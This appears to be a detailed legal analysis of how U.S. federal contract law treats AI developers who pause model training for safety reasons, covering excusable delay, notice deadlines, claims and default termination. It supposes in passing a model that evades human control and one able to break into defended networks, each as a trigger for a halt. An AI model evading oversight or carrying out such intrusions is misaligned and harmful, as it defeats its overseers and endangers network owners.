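| A test finds a dangerous ability | Doubtful, since it built the model | Possibly, if it tested carefully | Only if it had to stop | Time needed to investigate and fix the problem | Weak |
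| Its own safety policy requires a halt | Probably not | Possibly | Yes, but by its own choice | Only days the policy required | Very weak |
| The supplier of an underlying model pauses | Only if beyond the supplier's control too | Both must be blameless | Only if no other model would do | Until it could reasonably switch or resume | Weak if the supplier chose to pause; fair if a general ban forced it |
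| A security breach forces a halt | Possibly | Depends on its security | Yes, while it contains the breach | Containment and recovery | Fair with good security; otherwise weak |

### A regulator or court forbids the work

Suppose a new federal law bans training above a certain size until developers get a license. The developer can rely on the listed "acts of the Government", and it did not cause the ban. The agency could reply that the developer knew the law was coming, applied late or could have done other work in the meantime. Those arguments might reduce the number of days excused, but the delay should still be excused if the developer acted promptly.

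The developer's case is much weaker if a regulator halts one company's training run after finding that its model evades human control. The agency would cite *General Injectables* and argue that the regulator merely responded to a defective product. The developer's best reply is that the regulator acted as a precaution against a danger nobody had shown to be real. Chiron made a similar argument to its customers when it called the suspension of its license "force majeure", meaning an unforeseen event beyond its control, according to Pink Sheet's *CDC, Distributors Could Sue Chiron For Failing To Supply Fluvirin*. The Federal Circuit did not accept that kind of excuse from the distributor in *General Injectables*.

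Court orders raise the same question of responsibility. An injunction that bars every developer from using a dataset is a better excuse than one that punishes a single developer for stealing it. An order from a state or a foreign regulator is less certain to excuse a delay, because *Terraseis* limits "acts of the Government" to those of the United States. A developer could still argue that such an order meets the general test, since the listed causes are only examples.

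### A test finds a dangerous ability

The developer in the $40 million example might find on 1 March 2027 that its half-trained model can break into well-defended computer networks. The developer's best argument for excusing the delay would be that it did not choose this ability, could not have predicted it from earlier tests and used the best testing methods available. No careful company would have continued training without finding out more.

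The agency would answer that the developer chose the training data, methods and schedule. It would argue that the delay came from a management decision, because the test result did not physically prevent further training. It could also point to other companies that have found dangerous abilities in their models and allowed time for tests.

The agency has the better argument under a fixed-price contract. The developer's chances improve if the contract requires it to run the test and stop after a bad result, or if the government provided the part that caused the danger. Agreement among independent experts that the danger was unpredictable would help the developer show that it was not at fault, but would not settle whether the cause of the delay was beyond its control. Even a successful excuse would cover only the time needed for a reasonable investigation. If three weeks of tests answered the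 question and the developer spent seven more debating what to do, it should not expect all ten weeks to be excused.

### The developer's safety policy requires a halt

When a model reaches the danger level at which the developer's public policy calls for a pause, the developer can argue that it had no real choice but to pause. If the agency read the policy before signing the contract, the developer can also argue that both sides expected it to follow the policy.

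But a company can't normally create an excuse by making a promise to somebody else. It wrote the policy, set the threshold and can usually amend both. This is the weakest of the five reasons unless the contract incorporates the policy. If it does, the policy's effect depends on where it ranks in the contract's order of precedence. In the Energy Department's version of the commercial clause, an addendum outranks the paragraph on excusable delay, but an ordinary attachment ranks below it.

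State law could strengthen the developer's argument. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If the law applied when the pause began, the developer could argue that continuing would have been illegal. The agency would reply that the developer wrote the framework itself, and that a California statute is not an act of the United States government. The developer would still have a stronger argument than if it had relied on a purely voluntary promise.

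### The supplier of an underlying model pauses

Many developers adapt a model that another company makes. If that supplier halts access because of a safety concern, the developer may have no excuse for the delay even if it did nothing wrong. It has to show that the pause was beyond the supplier's control as well as its own, and that neither company was at fault. A supplier that chose to pause would probably fail that test for the same reasons a developer would.

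The developer's best argument is that the contract named the model, so the agency accepted the risk of relying on it. But the vaccine contract also identified Chiron as the manufacturer, and the distributor still lost. The argument would be much stronger if the agency provided access to the model, because the delay might then count as the government's.

Suppose instead that a general federal ban forces the supplier to stop for ten weeks, but the developer could switch to an unaffected rival model in four weeks. The developer has no spare time, so it would miss the original schedule even if it switched, and the fixed-price rule on other sources may not defeat its excuse. The agency could still argue that a reasonable developer would have switched, and that only four weeks are therefore excusable. The developer would need evidence that switching would take longer, for instance because the rival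 model lacked security approval for the agency's network.

### A security breach forces a halt

If hackers break into the developer's systems, it may have to stop training while it checks whether they copied or altered the model. The developer can argue that the attack was a crime by outsiders and that it had met every security requirement in the contract. An attack by a hostile state might count as an act of the "public enemy", although that phrase traditionally refers to forces at war with the country and would not cover ordinary criminals.

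The agency would look for negligence, such as an unpatched server, a reused password or an ignored warning. It could also cite *Terraseis* to argue that a company that accepts responsibility for security also accepts the risk that its defenses will fail. The outcome would depend largely on what the investigation found. The developer would have a fair excuse if the attackers used an unknown flaw in widely used software, but a poor one if it had known about the flaw for months.

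Suppose the developer finds the intruders on 1 March, takes four weeks to remove them and check the model, and then spends six more weeks installing better security than the contract requires. If the attack excuses delay, it probably excuses only the first four weeks. The delivery date would then move from 30 September to 28 October, and a model finished on 9 December would be six weeks late.

### Counting the days

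A board may closely examine how many days of a delay to compensate. In *Terraseis*, the government delivered the company's vibrating trucks, which the company needed to record data, 39 days late. Terraseis sought compensation for 28 days, and the board awarded it for six.

The board attributed only six days of delay, from 9 to 14 October, to the late trucks. Because of problems with weapons licenses, the crew did not start work until 4 October. It then needed five days to survey and clear the ground, so it could not have used the trucks before 9 October. From 15 October, the attacks would have stopped the recording anyway.

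That part of the case was about payment for government delay, but the same method is useful for deciding whether a delay is excused. As with a stop-work order, an AI developer should not expect credit for weeks it would have lost anyway. The developer should also identify which work continued, since a pause in training may not delay the whole project if engineers can finish other necessary tasks during it.

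### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its latest model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted to improve security and alignment, or how well a model's behavior matches human intentions. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. He said it would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress.

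The delay is not known to have caused any contract dispute. If a similar delay made a government project late, it would probably fail the first step of the test, because the company chose to raise its own standards. Amodei's essay would not help. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him describing the size of AI's risks as "something we could change with our actions". That is a reasonable argument for caution, but an agency's lawyer could quote it as evidence that the risks were within the company's control.

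Proving how many days the delay lasted could be difficult too. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and that the company alone decides when the pause ends. It also notes that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to protect the model's weights. A dated public filing is useful evidence that a delay was real, but this one described the delay as voluntary, which would weaken an argument that the company had no choice.

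### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These commitments do not themselves require anyone to stop training, and the accord is not known to have caused a contract dispute.

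A safety team or auditor might nevertheless recommend a halt. The developer could then argue that an act of government caused it to stop, because the President asked for the commitments and a company that depends on federal customers can't easily refuse. Months before the signing, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described technology companies offering safety ideas to keep getting federal contracts. The developer could also cite the Eastern Air Lines case, in which informal government requests helped to excuse late deliveries.

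The agency would answer that the developer acted voluntarily. The aircraft maker in the Eastern case was responding to pressure, backed by a statute, to put military orders first, whereas a private auditor's recommendation under the accord has no legal force. The White House asked for a general safety process, and the developer decided what to do with the results. The excuse is therefore weak for now, but it would be much stronger if a regulation or a contracting officer's written order required the developer to follow the auditor's recommendation.

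### Other defenses

Courts rarely accept commercial impracticability, the defense that performance would make no commercial sense. In *Jennie-O Foods*, the court refused to excuse a food company's default even though disease at two supplier farms had left it short of supplies. Seyfarth explains that the company may have to show that it tried every alternative source.

A ten-week pause that costs $3 million on a $40 million contract would fall far short of what this defense requires. The defense might work if every known way of building the promised model made it too dangerous for anyone to use. Even then, the agency could argue that the developer accepted that risk when it agreed to build something new.

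A developer may also have a defense if the government withheld vital knowledge. It must show that the government knew an important fact about the cost or length of the work, knew that the developer did not, and failed to disclose it. The developer must also have had no good reason to discover the fact itself. For example, a government laboratory might have learned in classified tests that a training method produces a dangerous ability, and then let an agency order a model that requires that method. If the developer discovers the problem halfway through, it could seek money as well as time. Its main difficulty would be proving what the government knew. In the A-12 aircraft case, state secrets prevented the courts from deciding this kind of defense.

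Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government does not have to pay for the effects of its public and general acts, such as a law that applies to everyone. In *Conner Brothers Construction Co. v. Geren* (2008), the Army kept a builder off a base for several weeks after the September 11 attacks. The Federal Circuit held that the exclusion was a sovereign act, so the Army did not have to pay for the delay.

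A general ban on certain training runs would probably have the same effect. The developer in the example could deliver on 9 December but would have to cover the $3 million. If the contracting officer instead stopped the work under 52.242-15, the developer could recover that money. The developer should therefore ask for a stop-work order as soon as a ban takes effect, though an agency that understands the difference may well refuse. The doctrine protects the government less when the government aims the act at its own contract, for example by banning one developer's training run to avoid paying for it.

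## Giving notice and making a claim in time

A developer with a good excuse for a pause can still lose the benefit of that excuse if it doesn't send the right document in time. Contractors have often described their delays to the government in letters, meetings and revised schedules, only for a judge to rule that none of these was a claim.

A developer gives notice to tell the contracting officer that something is delaying the work. The notice can be short, and it protects rights the developer may need later. In a request for equitable adjustment, the developer asks the contracting officer to change the price or schedule, which usually starts a negotiation. A claim is a formal demand for a decision under the Contract Disputes Act. It sets a deadline for the contracting officer to decide, can earn interest, and allows the developer to later appeal to a board or sue in the Court of Federal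 Claims.

A request can still be the better first step when the two sides are on good terms. In *ECC CENTCOM Constructors, LLC* (2018), the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals (ASBCA) noted that a request may let a contractor recover some costs that it could not recover while pursuing a claim. But a request does not replace a claim if the negotiation fails.

### The deadlines

The table uses the codified FAR clauses, so a developer whose contract includes overhaul deviations should check each deadline against its own copy.

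| Step | Where the rule is | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of excusable delay, construction | 52.249-10 | 10 days from the start of the delay, unless the contracting officer extends it |
| Notice of excusable delay, commercial contract | 52.212-4, paragraph (f) | As soon as reasonably possible after the delay starts, and again promptly when the cause ends |
| Notice of excusable delay, other fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts | 52.249-8, 52.249-9 and 52.249-14 | No fixed limit |
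| Asserting a right to an adjustment after a stop-work order | 52.242-15 | 30 days after the stoppage ends |
| Asserting a right to an adjustment after a change order, fixed-price contract | 52.243-1 | 30 days after receiving the order |
| Notice of a delay the government caused | 52.242-14 and 52.242-17 | No recovery of costs from more than 20 days before the written notice |
| Stating the amount sought for that delay | 52.242-14 and 52.242-17 | As soon as practicable after the delay ends, and no later than final payment |
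| Submitting a claim | Contract Disputes Act | Six years after the claim accrues |
| Contracting officer's decision, $100,000 or less | Contract Disputes Act | 60 days after a written request for a decision |
| Contracting officer's decision, over $100,000 | Contract Disputes Act | 60 days to decide or to name a date for the decision |
| Appeal to a board | Contract Disputes Act | 90 days after receiving the decision |
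| Suit in the Court of Federal Claims | Contract Disputes Act | 12 months after receiving the decision |

A contractor that misses one of these limits can sometimes still pursue its claim. Under *52.242-15 Stop-Work Order*, the contracting officer may accept a late proposal at any time before final payment if the facts justify it. According to *Year in Review* (2015), the Federal Circuit held in *Sikorsky* (2014) that the six-year limit is not jurisdictional, so the government has to raise it as a defense.

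The two 30-day limits start at different times. If the contracting officer halts training on 1 March and lifts the order on 10 May, the developer has until 9 June to assert its right. But if the officer changes the specifications on 1 March to require new safety tests, the limit under the changes clause expires on 31 March, which may be before the tests are finished.

A developer has 90 days to challenge a contracting officer's decision before a board, or 12 months to do so in court. King & Spalding incorrectly give 90 days for both. The same limits apply to a default termination, which is itself a contracting officer's decision. A developer that has not chosen between the board and the court should work to the 90-day limit.

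### What a late notice costs

Suppose the contracting officer in the $40 million example phones the developer on 1 March 2027 and tells it to halt training, but never issues a written order. The contract contains the Government Delay of Work clause, 52.242-17. The developer complies but does not write to the contracting officer until 12 April.

Under the clause, the developer can recover costs from 23 March, 20 days before its notice, but not for the 22 days from 1 March to 22 March. At $300,000 a week, it loses about $943,000 of the $3 million, which leaves about $2.06 million. Notice by 21 March would have protected the full amount, and each day of delay after that cost the developer about $43,000.

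The 20-day limit applies to costs, so the developer could still seek all ten weeks of extra time. It might also recover some of the money by proving that the contracting officer already knew about the halt. In *Hoel-Steffen Construction Co. v. United States* (1972), the Court of Claims refused to apply the notice rule in a suspension clause too technically when the government knew the relevant facts. That argument is a good fallback, but winning on it could take years, and the developer could have protected the same money by sending a short email on time.

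The fixed-price supply and cost-reimbursement clauses set no deadline for notice of an excusable delay, but waiting is risky. Under 52.249-14, the contracting officer has to investigate a delay if the developer asks. If the developer waits until after the delivery date to ask, the people who ran the test may have left, and the agency may suspect that the safety concern is an afterthought.

### What a claim must contain

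The developer must make its claim in writing, explain the basis for it, state what it wants and ask the contracting officer for a final decision. The claim needs no special form, and the request for a decision can be implicit. A developer seeking money should state an exact sum, and one seeking more time should state the total number of days and the new delivery date.

A developer must also certify any claim for more than $100,000. Under the required wording, quoted by King & Spalding, the signer certifies that the claim is made in good faith, that the supporting data are accurate as far as the signer knows, that the developer believes the government owes the stated amount, and that the signer has authority to act for the company. A developer can correct a flawed certificate later, but omitting it can defeat the claim. A claim for time alone may not need a certificate, though including one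 avoids a possible argument over whether it was required.

Whether a document counts as a claim depends more on its content than its title. According to Mondaq, the ASBCA treated a contractor's "Request for Price Modification" as a claim in *Mindseeker* (2024). The board applied an objective test from the Federal Circuit's *Zafer* decision, based on what the document would convey to a contracting officer. A developer can avoid a dispute over whether a document is a claim by writing "claim" at the top and asking for a final decision at the end.

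Mistakes about the sum have also become less dangerous since *ECC International Constructors* (2023), a Federal Circuit case separate from *ECC CENTCOM*. Conventus Law's *ASBCA Denies Government Motion to Dismiss* describes a later appeal in which the government argued that the contractor had not properly presented several of its claims. The board refused to dismiss them because the contractor had organized them by periods of delay and the board could calculate a sum for each. An AI developer could likewise give separate figures for the weeks it spent testing the model and the weeks it spent waiting for the agency's answer.

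If the contracting officer does not decide within the required time, the developer may treat the claim as denied and appeal. If the developer submits its $3 million claim on 7 June 2027, the contracting officer has until 6 August to decide or name a later date for the decision. If the developer receives a denial that day, it has until 4 November to appeal to a board, or until August 2028 to sue. If it submits the claim by 1 August, then by 30 September, when the model is due, it should have either a decision or a date for one.

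The developer normally has to keep working while it waits. A rule proposed on 23 June 2026 would extend that duty by revising 52.233-1 so that contractors must continue during any claim or appeal "arising under or relating to" the contract, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026). This would bring the broader duty of Alternate I into the basic clause and make it harder for a developer to stop because it believes the government broke the contract.

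### Why a defense may need its own claim

In *M. Maropakis Carpentry, Inc. v. United States* (2010), the Federal Circuit made it much riskier for a developer to wait to explain a pause until the government accuses it of being late.

In April 1999, the Navy hired Maropakis to replace the roof and windows of a warehouse in Pennsylvania for about $1.3 million. The company finished on 17 May 2001, 467 days late. Under the contract, it owed $650 for each day it was late.

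In August 2001, Maropakis asked for 447 more days for five reasons. One, accounting for 107 of those days, was the discovery of lead paint. According to the dissenting judge, nobody disputed that the government had ordered all work to stop and had taken that long to let the company remove the paint. This part of the delay was therefore much like a government safety stop.

The contracting officer rejected all five reasons in a letter eight days later and noted that some of the dates overlapped. The officer invited more information and stated that the letter was not a final decision. Maropakis sent nothing further until the following summer, when the Navy said it would charge $303,550 for lateness. The Navy kept the $244,036 it had not yet paid and asked for another $59,514.

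Maropakis replied in July 2002 that it would dispute the charge. It specifically mentioned only the 107 days and did not ask for a final decision. The Navy issued its own final decision in December, and Maropakis sued almost a year later.

The Court of Federal Claims refused to consider the extra time because Maropakis had never submitted a valid claim for it. The Federal Circuit agreed by two votes to one. The July letter did not state the total number of days, request a decision or include a certificate. The Navy's knowledge of the delays did not excuse these omissions, because the Contract Disputes Act permits suits against the government only on the Act's terms.

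Maropakis also argued that it was merely defending itself against the Navy's charge. The majority held that a time extension changes the contract, so a contractor has to make a claim for one even when using it as a defense. Maropakis had no other defense, so the Navy won without any court deciding who had caused the delay.

Judge Pauline Newman dissented, arguing that Maropakis wanted neither money nor a new contract term, and that a court with power to hear the government's claim can also hear the defense. She noted that the contracting officer had rejected the requests on their substance, without objecting to their form. Schooner and Kovacs criticized the decision for upsetting the commonly understood rules of these disputes. A contractor also may not know what defense it needs until the government makes its accusation. These objections are strong, but a developer still has to plan around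 the majority's rule.

### Defenses that need no claim

The Federal Circuit limited that rule in 2018. Midpage's *Securiforce International America, LLC v. United States* (2018) summarizes the dispute over a 2011 contract to deliver fuel to eight sites in Iraq. The government soon removed two sites through a termination for convenience. After Securiforce repeatedly postponed deliveries to the other sites, the government terminated the rest of the contract for default.

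Securiforce argued that removing the two sites was a serious breach that excused its later failures. The court held that Securiforce could raise this defense without first taking it to the contracting officer, because the defense relied on the contract as written. But the court repeated that a contractor must first submit a claim if its defense depends on changing the contract, for example by extending the deadline. Securiforce still lost because the court found no breach that excused its failures.

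The exception can be valuable. *Federal Circuit Further Clarifies Maropakis and CDA Interest Rule* (Inside Government Contracts, 2019) reports that in 2019 the Federal Circuit let the contractor KBR use a similar defense against an Army claim for more than $44 million. KBR did not need to file its own claim, even though winning would lead to a payment.

Whether an AI developer needs a claim depends on why it stopped work. If the contracting officer answered its safety report evasively, it could make the *Malone* argument, without a claim, about the government's duty to cooperate. If it argues that the test result entitles it to ten more weeks, it is asking for a new delivery date and needs a claim. It should submit one in both cases, because a judge might not accept that the evasive answer was a serious breach.

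### How the rule works after a default termination

The boards have applied *Maropakis* to contractors fighting a termination for default. *ECC CENTCOM* concerned a contract of about $40.3 million to build two buildings for the Navy in Bahrain by December 2015. ECC was still far from finished when the government terminated the contract in April 2016. ECC later argued that 218 days of its delay were excusable.

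The board refused to consider any of the 218 days as an excuse:

| Days | Reason for the delay | Why the board would not consider it |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | Late answers to questions, a missing piling crew and contract changes | ECC never submitted a request or claim for the time |
| 34 | Trouble getting key staff approved and into Bahrain | ECC sent a request for over $100,000 without a certificate, then drafted a claim but never submitted it |
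| 59 | A shortage of concrete blocks, combined with hot weather | ECC never gave the contracting officer a final number of days |

ECC asked the board to pause the case so it could submit a claim. The board refused because the request came too late and the extra days would probably not have changed the result. ECC then went to the Court of Federal Claims. *Strike When the Iron Is Hot* (McDowell and Altman, 2023) reports that in August 2023 the court barred claims that ECC should have raised before the board.

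A contractor can sometimes submit a missing claim after it appeals. In *Watts Constructors* (2019), the company submitted its delay claim only after the government had asked the ASBCA to rule against it. The contracting officer refused to decide the claim, Watts appealed that refusal too, and the board joined the two appeals. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watts Constructors ASBCA Decision* (2019) explains that the board found nothing in the Act that would shorten the six-year limit in this situation.

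The same fix may not work at the Court of Federal Claims. Once a dispute is before that court, the contracting officer loses authority to decide it, so the developer may be unable to get the decision it needs. A developer that has missed this step should get legal advice before choosing the court for its longer deadline.

Claims submitted after termination but before a lawsuit are safer. In *Sergent's Mechanical Systems, Inc. v. United States* (2026), the government terminated a hospital renovation contract in March 2021. Sergent's submitted a certified claim in May, received a denial in July and sued in August. The courts considered its excuses but rejected them on the merits. The Federal Circuit's opinion does not bind later courts and does not discuss *Maropakis*.

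A contractor that has not submitted a claim can also overturn a default termination if the government fails to prove that the termination was justified. In *Jaxon Construction* (June 2026), the ASBCA overturned a default termination because the Army had not shown that a roofer was unlikely to finish in time. But the board dismissed the roofer's request for more time because the roofer had never submitted a claim, as National Law Review's *ASBCA Converts Default Termination to Termination for Convenience* (2026) reports. *Jaxon* has no precedential value. In *West Point Utilities, LLC* (2025), the ASBCA similarly dismissed claims for damages that the contractor had not certified and submitted, but let the challenge to the termination continue.

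None of these contractors was developing AI, but the rule is procedural, and a board would have no obvious reason to waive it for a safety pause.

### What to record during a pause

The developer should start a file on the first day of the pause and include:

- **The evaluation result.** Save the model version, the test settings, the score and the danger threshold. Record whether a repeat test gave the same result.
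- **The decision.** Name the people who decided to pause, when they did so and what they knew. Keep any instruction from the government, with the sender's name and job.
- **The alternatives.** Explain why the developer could not continue with closer monitoring, halt only one part of the training or do other tasks first.
- **The blocked tasks.** List the work that stopped, the work that continued, and what the engineers and chips did each week.
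- **The effect on delivery.** Keep the last schedule from before the pause, then show how each lost week moved the completion date.

This file could also hurt the developer, because the government will quote any minutes that describe the pause as a voluntary choice to raise standards. The developer should still record its real reasons. A record that leaves them out could make a certified claim misleading, and other emails may reveal them anyway.

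The figures in a claim should agree across every document. ECC asked for 34 days for hot weather in one letter, then cut its request for all bad weather to nine days in another. Its expert later combined the heat with the block shortage, and its lawyers went back to asking for at least 34 days. The board could not reconcile the figures. The expert also argued that one contract change needed 71 extra days, although ECC's own schedule had allowed one day for that work.

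A schedule is useful evidence, but an agency engineer's approval of it may not extend the deadline. In *All Phase Services, Inc. v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2025), a government representative approved two roofing schedules that ran to June 2025 and copied the contracting officer on the emails. The contract did not let the representative extend the deadline. The contracting officer later told the company to submit a schedule ending on 10 October 2024, and the company did so without objecting. The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals held that October 2024 was the deadline.

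An AI developer can make the same mistake after a pause. If the agency demands a plan that still meets the 30 September deadline, the developer should state in its reply that it has claimed ten more weeks and that submitting the plan does not waive that claim.

### Findings that cannot go in an ordinary letter

The commercial clause, quoted in the Civilian Board's *Ryll International* (2011), requires the developer to give "full particulars" of an excusable delay. If the delay involves a dangerous model, disclosing those particulars could cause harm. A test report, for example, might describe an unknown flaw in a government network, or steps that would help someone make a weapon.

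A sensible solution is to split the notice between an ordinary letter and a technical report. The letter can give the date of the halt, the affected tasks, the relevant clause, the likely delay and the cause in general terms, such as "a safety evaluation result that prevents the next training run". The technical report goes through a channel the agency has approved for that information, and the letter identifies it by title and date. A later claim should refer to the report in the same way, so that the contracting officer has the full basis for the decision.

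If the contracting officer isn't cleared to read the report, the developer should still send that officer the ordinary letter and ask who may receive the report. A cleared engineer can judge the danger but normally can't extend the delivery date. If the security office needs two weeks to approve the report for transfer, the developer should send the letter without waiting for that approval.

Companies must handle classified information under the contract's security clause, now 52.204-2 in the codified FAR, which the June 2026 proposals would renumber 52.240-4. The proposals would also add clauses on controlled unclassified information, which needs protection but is not classified. These clauses would generally require companies to report incidents involving such information within 72 hours, but according to Hogan Lovells, they would apply only when a contract involves it. If they did apply,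 emailing the report to the wrong person could create another incident to report during the pause.

Some findings may be dangerous without falling into either category. The developer should ask for handling instructions before it sends details, and keep proof of when it asked. Ideally, the parties agree on a secure contact when the contract starts, because the person who knows the right channel may be hard to reach if a bad test result comes in at night.

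### Under an other transaction agreement

The Contract Disputes Act does not cover other transaction agreements, so a developer working under one has no statutory right to a decision within 60 days. If the agreements officer ignores the developer's letter, the silence does not legally count as a denial. The agreement therefore needs to set a deadline for an answer and a next step if none arrives.

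The *Maropakis* rule should not apply either, because it comes from the Act. A developer accused of delivering late could probably raise an excuse as an ordinary contract defense without first submitting a formal claim. But the agreement might make timely notice a condition of any extension, and a developer that gave notice late could then lose that defense. If the agreement requires notice of a technical problem within five days, for example, a developer that relies on the FAR's 10 or 20 days may miss the deadline.

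The agreement's wording also determines what the notice must contain and who must receive it. In a consortium, the developer may have to notify both the managing organization and the government, and a message to one may not count as notice to the other. If the agreement has no deadline, the developer should write to the agreements officer as soon as the pause begins and ask for a signed change to the affected milestone dates. An informal conversation at the next technical meeting may not change those dates.

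## Termination for default

If a developer's pause makes a model late, or looks likely to, the government can terminate the whole contract for default. The developer then gets nothing for the unfinished work and may have to pay to replace it. FAR subpart 49.4 sets out the procedure for fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts.

The equivalent in commercial contracts is termination for cause, for which contracting officers use subpart 49.4 only as guidance. Under paragraph (m) of 52.212-4, the government can also terminate a commercial contract if the developer fails to give adequate assurances of future performance when asked. A developer that reports an open-ended safety pause should expect the government to ask for these assurances.

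### The three grounds and the two warnings

The standard default clause for fixed-price supplies and services, 52.249-8, gives the government three grounds:

| Ground | Example in a safety pause | Must the government send a cure notice first? |
|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | The model is not ready on 30 September | No |
| Too little progress, so that performance is in danger | Training stopped in March and has no restart date | Yes |
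| Breach of another term | The developer stops sending the monthly test reports the contract requires | Yes |

In a cure notice, the contracting officer names the failure and gives the developer at least ten days to correct it. Ten days is very little time to investigate a dangerous capability, but the officer may allow longer. The developer should request more time in writing and still send a plan within the original ten days. The Court of Federal Claims held in *Sergent's Mechanical Systems* (2024) that a contractor must answer a valid cure notice with reasonable assurances that it will perform.

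The government does not need to send a cure notice to a contractor that has clearly and unconditionally refused to perform. A contractor that says "We will not train this model" could be refusing in this sense, but one that says it will decide on 14 June, after two more tests, should not be treated as refusing.

In a show-cause notice, the contracting officer asks the developer to explain why the government should not terminate the contract. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text, the officer should send one when practical, and may treat a failure to reply as an admission that the developer has no valid explanation. The developer should therefore reply even if it has already explained the pause by letter.

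### What the contracting officer has to consider

Before deciding, the contracting officer must review the options with technical staff and lawyers. Under the same text, the contracting officer must also consider:

- the contract and the relevant law
- the specific failure and the developer's explanation
- whether the government can buy the same thing elsewhere
- how urgently it needs the work, and whether a replacement would be faster
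- how essential the developer is to other government programs
- whether termination would stop the developer from repaying loans or progress payments
- any other relevant facts

Several of these factors favor a leading AI developer. Few companies can train the most capable models, and a replacement that starts from nothing in June is unlikely to finish before a developer that is halfway through. An agency may also depend on the same company for a model it already uses.

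However, a contracting officer who fails to consider the listed factors does not automatically lose on appeal. In *Eagle Peak*, a dispute about a road in Yellowstone National Park, the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals overturned a default termination because the contracting officer had not considered some of the factors. It did so without deciding whether the contractor was making enough progress. According to Inside Government Contracts' *It Makes No Deference* (2023), the Federal Circuit vacated that decision because the board had focused too heavily on the contracting officer's reasoning. The factors are therefore more useful for persuading the contracting officer before termination than for winning an appeal.

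Instead of terminating for default, the contracting officer can let the developer continue on a revised schedule or finish the work through an acceptable third party. If the government no longer needs the work and the developer owes no damages, the two sides can sign a settlement in which neither pays. A revised schedule is usually best for a developer that expects to restart, and the developer might offer a lower price or extra testing in return.

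If the contracting officer decides before sending the final notice that the failure was excusable, the government may not terminate for default, though it may still terminate for convenience. If the officer has not yet decided, the government can terminate for default first and decide in writing as soon as possible afterwards whether the failure was excusable. A developer could therefore lose its contract while the agency is still reviewing its test report.

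The final notice must identify the default, end the developer's right to continue, warn that the government may charge the developer for a replacement, and explain the right to appeal. Receipt of the notice starts the appeal deadlines. PubKGroup's *Courts, Boards, & GAO* describes a contractor that appealed more than 90 days after receiving a notice that left out its appeal rights. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals still treated the appeal as late because the contractor had not relied on the omission to its detriment.

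### What the June 2026 proposal would change

The overhaul's model text has a confusing cross-reference. It requires a ten-day cure notice for failures under paragraph (a)(1) of the default clause, but that paragraph includes late delivery, for which the text requires no notice. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), the June proposal on terminations, corrects this by limiting the mandatory cure notice to poor progress and breaches of other terms. For late delivery, contracting officers would send a show-cause notice when practicable. They could also combine the two notices in one document.

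The proposal drops a sentence in the model text that protects contractors. That sentence requires a contracting officer to send a notice setting a new deadline when the agency may seem to have waived the old one. The case law on waiver would still apply, but contracting officers would no longer have that reminder in the regulation.

Under the model text, the contracting officer generally decides before terminating whether to buy a replacement. The proposal would also have that planning start after the termination notice, without delaying it, so an agency might terminate before it finds out that nobody else can train the AI model in time.

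The proposal was not yet final in early December 2026. According to Mondaq, the council changed little in the termination rules after an earlier round of comments, so the final wording may be close to the proposal.

### Who proves what

In *Lisbon Contractors v. United States* (1987), the Federal Circuit held that the government must prove a default termination was justified. It called default termination a drastic sanction that requires good grounds and solid evidence. To terminate for poor progress, the contracting officer must have reasonably believed that there was "no reasonable likelihood" of the contractor finishing all the work in the time left. The government does not have to prove that timely completion was impossible, but it cannot rely on slow work alone. Lisbon's termination was converted to one for convenience.

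The Armed Services Board applied the same approach in *Pinewood* (2025). Florida Construction Legal Updates' *Establishing Justification for Termination for Default* quotes the board as saying that the test is objective and depends on the evidence, not on what the contracting officer believed. The board compares the work the contract still requires with the time remaining, and looks for "tangible, direct evidence" that the contractor would be late.

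If the government succeeds, the contractor must prove that the delay was excusable or that the government seriously breached the contract first.

Boards and courts decide these questions afresh, so the developer can produce test results the contracting officer never saw, and the government can defend the termination on grounds the officer never mentioned. Arnold & Porter's *The End of the Road* (2025) concludes from the later *Eagle Peak* proceedings that a contractor should document events as they happen, because the outcome may depend on those records.

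The government sometimes fails at the first step. In *Jaxon*, the roofing case, National Law Review reports that the board accepted there may have been numerous problems with the contractor's performance, but the Army could not show that the contractor was unlikely to finish on time. An agency that objects to a safety pause likewise has to show that the pause makes timely delivery unlikely.

The termination must also be based on the developer's performance. The Federal Circuit repeated in *Eagle Peak* that a default termination cannot be a pretext. If a developer is on schedule and the agency terminates because it refused to drop its usage policy, the developer has a strong argument against the termination unless the refusal breached the contract. If the developer is three months behind schedule, the agency's other motives will probably matter much less.

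### Progress when an evaluation has stopped training

No tribunal appears to have decided what counts as progress in training a model. In *Eagle Peak*, the Federal Circuit listed evidence that a tribunal may consider: the share of the work completed, the time remaining, missed milestones, trouble with suppliers, and the contractor's finances and record. In *Magwood Services, Inc. v. General Services Administration*, Chadwick (2018) applied the "no reasonable likelihood" test to a construction contract and upheld the termination.

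Suppose the developer in the $40 million example chose to pause on 1 March 2027 and, instead of restarting after ten weeks, is still paused on 2 June. It has about 30 weeks of work left but only 17 weeks until 30 September. Unless it can get more time, that shortfall alone would probably justify terminating the contract for failure to make progress.

The result could be different if the delay is excusable. Extending the delivery date by the 93 days since 1 March would move it to 1 January 2028, which leaves about 30 weeks for 30 weeks of work. The developer could then still finish on time if it restarts immediately. It would have to claim the extension, and if it waits another month to restart, that month's delay would have to be excusable too.

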